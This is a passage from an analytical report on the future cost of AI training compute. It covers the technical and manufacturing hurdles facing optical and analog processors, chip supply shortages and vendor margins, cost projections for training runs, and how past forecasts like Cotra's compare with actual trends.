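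If the new device is instead faster at the same price, the cost of the rest of the data centre is spread over more operations. The time that training spends on steps other than multiplying tables of numbers then limits the gain. Given Nvidia's measurements of that time, instant multiplication would make training 3.3 times as fast for Llama-3 405B and less than twice as fast for DeepSeek-V3.

### Conversion

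In analog in-memory chips, the converters that digitise the results use up to 60% of the energy, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025). At that share, a chip would become only 1.7 times as efficient even if everything else on it used no energy. *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) reports that converters also often take up nearly 80% of the area, which makes the chip more expensive.

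Larger arrays spread each conversion over more multiplications, but they also make each conversion harder, as *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) explains. The largest possible sum of h products in a column grows in proportion to h, but a typical sum grows only with √h. In a column of 1,024 cells, typical sums therefore fill about 1/32 of the converter's range, which wastes five bits of its resolution.

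Where electrical noise is the limit, each extra bit of resolution quadruples the energy per conversion, so recovering five bits takes 4⁵ = 1,024 times as much. The larger array also does 1,024 times as many multiplications per conversion, so it saves no energy per multiplication. At lower resolutions, each extra bit only about doubles the energy, so larger arrays still save energy.

Chen, Stouraiti and Verma reduce the problem by using high resolution only for the parts of a model that are most sensitive to errors. They estimate that this makes the main multiplications about seven times as efficient as 8-bit digital arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy. Two of the three also work for EnCharge, which sells this kind of chip. The estimate comes from a model of the hardware, and it applies to running finished models rather than training them.

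*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) estimates the efficiency of three common optical computing designs, counting lasers, amplifiers and converters. At best, the designs reach about 15, 10 and 0.4 trillion operations per joule, with 8-bit inputs and roughly 4-bit weights. Even the best design is only about as efficient as a data centre full of Rubin chips working at 4 bits, and the Rubin figure includes memory, which the optical estimates leave out.

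Other designs look better. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, simulated complete photonic systems, including memory, and found that one used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) describes a chip called ACCEL that avoids most converters by passing light signals straight to analog electronics, and reports that the chip performs nearly 75,000 trillion operations per joule. But a large language model has dozens of layers, and noise would build up from one layer to the next without digital steps in between.

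### Noise and changing weights

Noise from lasers, detectors and temperature changes typically limits optical processors to 4–8 bits of precision, according to *Beyond Silicon* (2026). Digital chips already train models with 8-bit numbers, but they add up the products in longer formats, whereas analog noise affects the sum itself. During training, those errors carry over from the forward pass to the backward pass and then into the weights. If noise made a run take twice as many steps, each step would have to cost less than half as much for the developer to save money.

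Processors that store weights also have to rewrite them after every training step. In *Opto-ViT-v2*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated this for a photonic chip adapting an image model with 86 million weights to new tasks. Updating every weight took about 170 million optical writes per step, because the chip needs one copy of the weights for the forward pass and another for the backward pass, and these writes were the main bottleneck. The team then froze the original weights and trained only 8,448 extra numbers, which cut the writes about 10,000-fold. This method works for adapting a finished model but not for training one from scratch, because there are no good weights to freeze yet.

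Each analog memory cell can hold only a few distinct values, and a pulse that raises a weight changes it by a different amount than a pulse that lowers it. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) shows mathematically that these flaws leave an error that more training does not remove. It proposes using several arrays for each table of weights, with later arrays correcting the errors of earlier ones, but this takes more cells per weight.

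About a third of the arithmetic in training doesn't use the stored weights. Two of the six operations per weight per token calculate how the weight should change, by multiplying signals from the forward pass by signals from the backward pass. Some analog arrays can make this change directly, by sending pulses along the rows and columns to alter the cell where they meet, but then the errors just described apply. If digital chips do this third of the arithmetic instead, the total cost of the arithmetic falls only to a third, even if analog multiplication is free.

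Training can reuse each set of weights enough to limit the time lost to reloading. Zhu and colleagues report that compact optical elements take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to reprogram. An array running at 5 GHz could process 50 to 50,000 lists of inputs in that time, so it would have to process at least that many with each set of weights to spend half its time calculating. Large training runs allow this because they process millions of tokens between updates. Attention allows less reuse because its tables change with the text.

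### Software and yield

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* estimates that GPUs still bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, although Google and Amazon have made their own chips for years. A compiler, or translation program, can let existing models run on a new kind of processor. *LightCode* (2025) describes one that divides a language model between a GPU and a photonic unit. In simulations, moving the multiplications to the photonic unit saved a lot of energy, but the fastest arrangements often kept them on the GPU. Giving up speed to save energy makes little financial sense for an owner who pays far more for hardware than for electricity.

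New chips also tend to start with low yields. For the B200, Epoch AI assumes that 40–70% of the logic chips work and that 65–95% of the finished packages do, even though TSMC has long experience with similar products. A failed package ruins the memory inside it. Suppose a company got its processors for free, put them in packages with the same memory as the B200, and half of the packages failed. The memory would then cost $5,800 per working package, about $1,000 more than the roughly $4,800 that memory, logic and failed packages together cost for a B200.

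### Why photonic companies turned to data links

Solving one of these problems often makes another worse. Larger optical arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication, but they lose more light. In a mesh of beam splitters with 100 inputs, light passes through about 100 splitters in a row. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give a loss of about 5% at each, which leaves 0.5% of the light at the end. These splitters need constant power to hold their weights. A version that holds them without power loses about 7% at each splitter and leaves 0.1%, so it needs five times as much laser power. Small manufacturing errors also add up, so a larger mesh needs more precise manufacturing or extra circuits to correct them.

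*Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (2026) cites models in which the energy advantage of optical processors grows with the size of the AI model. But there is no practical optical memory, so a larger AI model's weights still have to come from the same electronic memory that GPUs use.

Data links avoid most of these problems. A link carries ones and zeros, so a little noise does no harm. It stores no weights, and programs written for GPUs run unchanged. Lightmatter had raised $850 million by October 2025, and its recent products are mostly links. Celestial AI and Ayar Labs also focus on moving data.

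*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* calls the change of direction "not a promising sign" for optical computing, but expresses hope that optical links will help the field grow later. Both points seem right. Links sell first because they are easier to make and use, and their sales could pay for the better lasers, modulators and factories that optical processors also need.

### Replies from the new-processor view

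One reply is that developers can redesign models to suit the device. In Harold's *Executive interview*, Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, argues that optical chips can compute complex functions such as Fourier transforms with almost as few resources as multiplication. He says models built from such functions need less data, citing a 50-fold reduction for an image generator and a six- to eightfold reduction for image classification.

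Transformers are a precedent, since they replaced earlier language models partly because they process all the words of a text in parallel, which suits GPUs. But Förtsch's figures are a company's own and cover only images, and he says he would still choose a GPU for large amounts of matrix multiplication. No model designed for an unconventional processor has matched the best conventional language models.

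A new device could also do just part of the work. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues ran the first layer of a small image-recognition network on a photonic multiplier and the later layers on an IBM analog chip. The system was 97.7% accurate, about one percentage point below a digital version. For training, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that analog arrays could do the multiplications while digital circuits handle the sensitive sums and weight updates. It also suggests doing full training on conventional chips and using analog ones to run or adapt the finished model.

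Reinforcement learning makes this division of work more attractive. The model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, and its weights stay fixed while it generates them. If generation made up half the cost of a run and a new device cut that part to one-seventh, the whole run would cost about 43% less.

The third reply, that existing factories can make many of these devices, has the best evidence. They can make EnCharge's capacitor-based chips, and Q.ANT makes its chips with 90 nm technology in a reused 1990s factory, where it produces a new version every three months. This avoids the cost of a leading-edge factory. But Q.ANT is looking for manufacturing partners and runs only a pilot line, which provides little evidence about yields in mass production.

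### The test and the time it takes

A new processor makes training cheaper only if it lowers the cost of a training run that produces an equally good model:

cost of run = number of systems × hours × hourly cost of each system

The hourly cost of training has to cover the complete system, including memory, converters, networking, power and the building, at mass-production prices and yields. The number of hours has to include any extra steps that noise causes. If each operation costs a tenth as much but the run needs three times as many, the run costs 30% as much. No optical, analog or thermodynamic processor has been shown to make training cheaper by this measure, because none has trained a large model.

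Google's TPU shows how fast a new chip can reach large-scale use under good conditions. Google started the project in 2013 and had TPUs working in its data centres in 2015. The first version could only run models that were already trained, and a second version that could also train them followed in 2017. The conditions were good because Google used ordinary digital silicon, wrote its own software and was its own customer.

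New kinds of device have taken longer. Researchers published the capacitor-based design behind EnCharge's chips in 2019, and the company announced its first product, which runs models but does not train them, in 2025. An optical chip recognised spoken vowels in 2017, but it took until 2025 for Lightmatter to publish a description of an optical processor that could run standard AI models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* still places optical computing for the largest language models at the research stage in 2026.

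Judging by these cases, a device that works as a prototype today would probably need three to five years to become a product that can train models, and another three to five to reach high-volume production. Mass use would then begin between about 2032 and 2036, or somewhat earlier if AI speeds up the design and software work. If the performance per dollar of conventional chips improves by 20% a year, it will be three to six times today's level by then.

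## Whether factory capacity and sellers' margins set the price

When factories can't make as many chips as people want, sellers keep any saving in production as profit, so a chip can become cheaper to make without becoming cheaper to buy. AI chips are in short supply in late 2026. In October, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between demand and supply was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC built new factories, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a Chinese news report.

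### From lithography machines to finished chips

Making an AI chip requires lithography machines to print the wafers, a leading-edge factory to process them, a packaging line and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), all of which are in short supply.

| Link | State in 2026 | Planned growth | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | about 65 EUV machines | 30% in 2027, at least another 30% under study for 2028 | about a year per step, in existing buildings |
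| Leading-edge wafers | demand far above supply | N2 capacity to more than double in 2027; four N3 factories to open in 2027–28 | under two years for another factory, five to seven for a new node |
| Packaging | too tight for customers to grow as they wish | new factories in Taiwan and Arizona | not disclosed |
| HBM | almost no unsold supply into 2028 | several very large factories | in phases over several years |

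ASML makes the EUV machines that print a chip's finest layers. In July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 of the standard model that year. It planned 30% more for 2027, or about 85, and was studying a further 30% for 2028, or about 110. By October it no longer thought this was enough for either year and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Six months earlier, ASML's chief executive had said several times that the company would not be the bottleneck, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki.

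ASML can expand fairly quickly because its current plans need no new clean rooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September for later growth, Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports. The machines are also getting faster. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists a model specified at 260 wafers an hour and a light source that should allow about 330 by 2031.

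Memory makers and processor makers compete for ASML's machines, so supplying memory factories to relieve the HBM shortage leaves fewer machines for TSMC. Memory made up 49% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026. ASML expected memory sales to grow by more than 75% over the year and advanced logic sales to grow by 25%.

Adding wafer supply takes longest when the process is new. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Building another factory for an existing process takes much less time. In October, TSMC announced an additional N3 factory in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of the call. Three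 other N3 factories should open in Tainan, Arizona and Japan in 2027 and 2028. A shortage of wafers made with an existing process can therefore ease within two or three years, but more spending can't make the next process available much sooner.

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on capacity in 2026, 70–80% of it on advanced processes. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28–30 billion at N2. If all the money for advanced processes went into new N2 lines, it would pay for capacity of 70,000 to 90,000 wafers a month. Analysts expect TSMC to spend more in 2027. Their forecasts average $75 billion, and the highest is $90 billion.

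TSMC could build even more, but it doesn't trust the sum of its customers' forecasts. Wei believes each customer is honest, but said "all the truth together is not a truth", presumably because rivals each plan to win the same business. TSMC sends its own staff to check whether data centres are being built on schedule. This caution protects it from idle factories, but the shortage will last if the customers are right.

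Chipmakers can also shift wafers from other products to AI chips. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%. If wafer use is roughly proportional to revenue, switching every phone wafer to AI would give a one-time increase of only about a third in AI's wafer supply.

Packaging can delay chips after the wafers are finished. In July, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel. TSMC spends 10–20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, so packaging gets at most about $13 billion in 2026.

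High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the hardest supply constraint to ease soon. Bajarin wrote in April that essentially all of the supply was committed into 2028. ASML reports that memory makers plan several "megafabs", which will open in phases over the coming years.

### What scarcity has done to prices

TSMC has raised its prices only modestly. In June, *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) put the reported increase at 5–10% on processes that make up 74% of TSMC's wafer business. This hardly affects the price of compute. The logic chips in a rack of 72 GB200s cost about $65,000 to make, so a 10% increase adds $6,500 to a rack that costs $5.9 million, including its share of the data centre. Even if Nvidia raised its price to keep the same percentage margin, the total would rise by less than 0.5%.

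TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has also risen. It was 62.3% at the end of 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. If costs had stayed the same, prices would have had to rise 17% (0.377 ÷ 0.323) to produce that gain, but TSMC credits much of it to lower costs and fuller factories. Wei said the company would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that. TSMC therefore leaves part of the profit from scarcity to companies such as Nvidia.

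Memory makers have shown less restraint in pricing. ASML attributes rising prices for both HBM and ordinary memory to short supply, and Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. A company that goes from a 50% margin to 86% with the same costs has raised its prices to about 3.6 times their earlier level. Higher memory prices also affect buyers of AI systems. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory accounts for $2 million of a $7.8 million Rubin rack.

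Developers who rent chips also pay the owner's margin. SemiAnalysis put the retail rent of a GB300 at $5.00 an hour, more than twice the $2.31 that the chip costs a very large owner. Part of the difference covers the time when chips stand idle. If customers rent a chip 70% of the time, the owner's cost per rented hour is $3.30.

Rents for older chips are a good measure of scarcity, because the owners have already paid for the chips and will accept almost any rent that covers the running costs. An H100 does 40% as much 16-bit arithmetic as a GB300, so at $2.00 an hour it would match the GB300's price per operation. Renters have a reason to pay more than that only if they can't get enough of the newer chips or if the newer chips don't suit their work.

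The price of a new H100 fell only slightly as the model aged, even after the GB300 arrived and offered much better value. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the H100 and the similar H200 fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion at the end of 2025. Buyers moved to the new chips, and Nvidia never had to cut the old chips' prices enough to match the new ones' value for money.

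### How much of the price is margin

Epoch AI counts the price of Google's TPU v6e as only what Google pays its suppliers. On that basis, the TPU gave 5.88 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.33 times, so the TPU's performance per dollar was about 2.5 times the GB300's.

Google's advantage in late 2025 was mostly that it didn't pay Nvidia's margin, which can account for the whole gap in performance per dollar. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs in the mid-70% range. At 75%, a GB300 that sells for about $42,000 costs about $10,500 to make. Its performance per dollar of production cost is then 9.3 on the same scale, four times its performance per dollar of sale price. The TPU scores 5.88, although that figure still includes the partners' profit. The GB300's score relies on 4-bit arithmetic, and at 16 or 8 bits it falls to 6.2, about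 level with the TPU.

The table shows how the price of compute would change if Nvidia charged less. It uses the earlier assumptions for a GB300 and keeps the rest of the rack and electricity at current prices.

| Nvidia's gross margin | Price of a GB300 | Price of 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $42,000 | $0.69 |
| 50% | $21,000 | $0.45 |
| 37%, which matches the TPU's value | $16,700 | $0.40 |
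| 0% | $10,500 | $0.33 |

A zero margin is unrealistic because Nvidia has to pay for research and software out of its gross profit. Matching the TPU is a more plausible lower bound and would cut the price of compute by 42%. Buyers would then get 1.7 times as much compute per dollar, the same gain as 16 months of growth at 49% a year or three years at 20%.

Cheaper memory would also help. If the 86% margin applies to the $2 million of memory in a Rubin rack, that memory costs about $280,000 to make. At a 50% margin, it would sell for $560,000, and the rack would cost $6.4 million, 18% less. Compared with a GB300 rack at its existing price, Rubin's gain in performance per dollar at 4 bits would rise from 20% to about 47%. At 16 bits, an 18% loss would become a very small gain. The memory shortage may therefore explain much of Rubin's disappointing value, though HBM may earn a different margin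 from the company's other memory.

Gains from falling margins can happen only once because a margin can't stay below zero for long. Suppose Nvidia's margin dropped from 75% to 37% over five years while the chips and their production costs stayed the same. Performance per dollar would grow by 11% a year, which would look like technical progress, but the growth would end when the margin stopped falling. Margins can also rise, as they did for memory in 2026, and hide real progress.

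Competition could lower margins before the shortage ends. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. But TSMC uses the same leading-edge processes for CPUs, GPUs and custom chips, and Wei said it works with customers to balance wafers among them, so an extra TPU often means one fewer GPU. While total output is fixed, Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so it has little reason to cut prices to match the value TPUs offer.

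### Total compute can grow while its price stalls

Despite this, the world's supply of compute has kept growing. The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

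Growth in the compute sold equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted sales figures show that almost all the growth came from spending in one year, while most came from better performance per dollar in another.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

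Compute grew fastest in the year when its price hardly changed. Over a longer period, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 26% a year, and bigger budgets accounted for three of every four doublings in performance.

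Budgets can't keep growing like this for long. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to spend more. If they cut back just as the new factories open in 2027 and 2028, prices could fall sharply with no change in technology. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

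This makes prices from the shortage years poor evidence for either side of the argument about conventional chips. Much of the cost of a Rubin rack comes from expensive memory, so its high price doesn't show that transistors have reached their limits. A later fall in price wouldn't support the design-gains view if it came from thinner margins. The production cost of each operation is a better test because it leaves out the sellers' profits. There is still some support for the manufacturing-limit view on that measure, because the equipment for each wafer has become more expensive.

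### Whether new processors avoid the queue

Some new processors can be made in factories with spare capacity. In July, TSMC said that demand for its older processes was not that strong outside a few products such as power-management chips and image sensors. Optical circuits don't need the newest processes, so a company making thousands of them would not have to outbid Nvidia for N3 wafers.

The other parts of an optical processor system are harder to get. Optical processors still need electronic memory, so their makers would probably have to bid for HBM against much larger customers. The processors also need lasers, and 张 reports that an analyst on TSMC's October call said lasers for networking were also in short supply. TSMC has just started production of COUPE, its own platform for optical links, and expects demand to grow, so makers of optical processors may have to compete with makers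 of optical links for parts.

Analog in-memory chips avoid HBM but use far more silicon instead, and superconducting processors would need production lines that nobody has built at scale.

A start-up that needs a leading-edge process faces a long wait. Wei said that choosing a manufacturer, running test chips, preparing capacity and reaching volume production takes about five years. Large customers also share their product plans with TSMC years ahead, which a company with an unproven device can't easily do.

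The shortage may help new processors less than it seems to. High prices for conventional chips attract investors to alternatives, but few are likely to reach mass production before the 2030s, when the factories now under construction will be running. Nvidia could also cut its prices. A new processor that delivers 1.7 times as much compute per dollar as a GB300 does today would lose its whole advantage if Nvidia cut its margin to 37%, even if Nvidia's chips didn't improve.

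## What each view implies for the cost of training

Suppose a developer pays $1 billion for a training run today. At a GB300's price of 69 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, that buys about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. If performance per dollar grows at a yearly rate g, the same computation n years later costs

$1 billion ÷ (1 + g)ⁿ

The table shows the result for five paths, in today's dollars.

| Growth in performance per dollar | View it represents | After 5 years | After 10 years |
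|---|---|---|---|
| None | manufacturing-limit view, strict form | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% a year | manufacturing-limit view, mild form | $620 million | $390 million |
| 37% a year | design-gains view, cautious form | $210 million | $43 million |
| 49% a year | design-gains view, recent trend continues | $140 million | $19 million |
| 10% a year, plus one tenfold jump in year 8 | new-processor view | $620 million | $39 million |

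These paths are illustrations, not forecasts. The 10% rate is an assumption, slightly above the 6% a year by which TSMC's nodes raise speed at the same power. The 49% rate is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2023, and 37% is near the bottom of the interval around that estimate. Real prices will move in steps as new chips arrive, and changes in sellers' margins can raise or lower them between releases.

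The new-processor path ends up about as cheap as the cautious design-gains path, because growth of 10% a year plus a tenfold jump equals steady growth of about 38% a year. But the savings come later. In year 7, just before the jump, the run still costs $510 million on the new-processor path, compared with $110 million on the design-gains path, which grows 37% a year.

A tenfold jump would also be hard to achieve with one new device. Even if GPUs were free, a data centre would be only 1.6 times cheaper, so the device would have to do about ten times as much work with the same networking, power and building.

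The steeper paths also need chips to become more energy-efficient. Electricity accounts for about $81 million of the $1 billion run. If efficiency improved by 15% a year, the rate TSMC reports for its nodes, electricity for the same computation would cost $20 million after ten years, more than the whole run costs on the 49% path. At the 30% a year that Veedrac estimated for recent AI chips, electricity would cost $6 million, leaving $13 million for everything else. The recent price trend can therefore last a decade only if better design keeps saving energy as well as money, or if electricity gets much cheaper.

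### The largest training runs

Developers usually train larger models rather than repeat old computations. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of the largest runs rose about 3.5-fold a year.

If compute grows fivefold and performance per dollar grows 49%, spending has to grow

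5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4-fold

a year, close to the observed rate. With no improvement in hardware, spending would have to grow fivefold.

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms show how much each one contributes. The contribution of cheaper hardware is

log 1.49 ÷ log 5 = 0.173 ÷ 0.699 ≈ 25%

and larger budgets supply the other three-quarters. The next table repeats the calculation for the slower paths. Its last two columns start from a $1 billion run and count the years until a run costs $50 billion, about what OpenAI committed to spend on all its compute in 2026 according to Epoch AI, and $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP.

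| Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in spending needed | Share of growth from hardware | Years to $50 billion | Years to $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 3.4-fold | 25% | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 37% | 3.6-fold | 20% | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 4.5-fold | 6% | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| None | 5-fold | 0% | 2.4 | 3.5 |

If chips stopped improving but budgets kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the compute used for frontier training would grow 3.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. A thousandfold increase would then take 5.7 years instead of 4.3. A new processor that made compute ten times cheaper would provide a gain equal to about 17 months of growth at the fivefold rate.

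### When spending limits take over

Budgets can't grow 3.4-fold a year for long. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. But spending by the companies that build most of the data centres is growing more slowly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. If the two figures cover roughly the same spending, the projected increase is about half.

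The largest training runs can grow faster than total spending for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. If they took over all the rest, they would have about four times as much compute, enough for only ten months of growth at fivefold a year. The compute sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so a training run that grows fivefold a year needs double the share of it each year.

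Training also uses chips that could be serving customers. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. A developer that moves chips from customers to a training run gives up revenue it needs to pay for the run. Cheaper compute doesn't reduce this competition for chips much if people mainly respond by using more, as Axios says they have so far.

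Once budgets reach a ceiling, they might grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Compute for the largest training run would then grow 53% a year if performance per dollar kept improving by 49%, 13% if it improved by 10%, and 3% if it didn't improve at all. In the first case, hardware's share of the growth would rise from a quarter to more than nine-tenths. The three views therefore differ most in what they imply for the years after the spending boom. In the table above, a complete stall brings the $300 billion ceiling forward by only 14 months, but it would nearly stop the growth of training runs after that.

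### How earlier forecasters handled the question

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model of when a developer could afford to train an AI system with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of one million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

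Cotra's reasons for her price forecast, quoted at length in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, drew on all three views. She thought the slow progress of the 2010s probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, but she gave weight to the older, faster trend because it had held through several changes of hardware. She expected a one-time sixfold gain from specialised design, with about threefold from moving data less and twofold from using 8-bit numbers. She was also willing to bet that optical computing or something similar would eventually push prices below the plateau in her forecast. She called her price forecasts the least robust numbers in her report, especially for the years after 2040.

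Cotra forecasts that the price of computing will fall by at most six orders of magnitude, a limit that is hard to reach with conventional chips. At the energy limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, the cost of electricity alone would keep the price from falling more than about 9,000-fold, or just under four orders of magnitude. At Cotra's rate, a fall of that size would take about 33 years. The rest of the fall she forecasts depends on new processors or much cheaper electricity.

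The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked similar questions of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median answers implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years. Hadshar writes that the long-run gap between the superforecasters and Cotra comes mostly from different views of how likely new technologies such as optical computing were to lower prices. One team described the same split among its members. Some saw computing power as "range bound by current manufacturing processes", while others expected processors to start working in a completely different way.

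Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected performance per dollar to improve 10- to 100-fold in 15 years, with a central estimate of about 38-fold. Sanders had studied alternatives to the silicon transistor for his doctorate, and neither saw a real successor to it. They started from Nvidia's move from the A100 to the H100, which had about 50% more transistors in the same area, a 40% faster clock and 50% more operations per transistor per cycle. Together these changes roughly tripled speed, but systems cost 1.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose only 2.1-fold in three years. The number of transistors per dollar fell slightly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected density and clock rates to improve more slowly after that, and most of the remaining gains to come from design.

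| Forecast | Price halves every | Growth in performance per dollar | Cost of the $1 billion run after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4.1 years | 18% a year | $180 million |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, central figure | 2.9 years | 27% a year | $92 million |
| Cotra | 2.5 years | 32% a year | $63 million |
| Trend since 2023 | 1.7 years | 49% a year | $19 million |

All three forecasts underestimated how fast performance per dollar would grow from 2023 to 2025, but two of them look close over a longer period. From the A100 of 2020 to the GB300 of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 30% a year, between Cotra's rate and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

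Rental prices give a separate check. In May 2023 the lowest price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found for an H100 was $4.76 an hour. A GB300 now rents for about $5.00 an hour and performs 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second. A renter therefore gets 2.4 times as much computing per dollar as three and a half years ago, a gain of roughly 28% a year before inflation. Over fifteen years, that rate would give a 41-fold improvement, close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's central figure, while 49% a year would give nearly 400-fold.

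The forecasters were less accurate about the starting price level. In 2022 Cotra updated her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, after allowing for big buyers' discounts and utilisation of about 50%. A GB300 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar at 35% utilisation, and 2 × 10¹⁸ at the speed Nvidia's engineers reached with DeepSeek-V3. Her figure was about twice what a well-run training job gets, although inflation since 2020 explains part of the gap.

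The superforecasters' figure of 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar for 2024 was too low. The tournament's question covered only the chip's retail price. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at its 16-bit peak for 100 million seconds performs 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, nearly five times as many. One team found that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article.

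### Why spending and algorithms mattered more

The superforecasters were most wrong about budgets. They expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double every 8.4 years after that. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a frontier run grows 3.5-fold a year, which means it doubles in less than seven months. Hadshar noted in 2023 that a run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024.

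The superforecasters' price and spending forecasts together imply that compute for the largest training run would grow about 29% a year. Cotra's forecasts imply about 87%, and the actual growth has been 400%. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The slower growth in spending caused more of that shift than any other input.

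A 2026 review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reaches a similar conclusion about Cotra's model. It relies on a report card by John Crox, who compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of compute. But she expected better algorithms to make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

The review combines compute and algorithms into "effective compute", which counts a doubling of efficiency as equal to a doubling of operations. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting the algorithmic figure alone would raise her forecast to

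3.6 × 3.0 ÷ 1.3 = 8.3-fold

which closes about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She took her estimate mostly from one study of image recognition, where the task was easy and researchers had already found most of the large gains.

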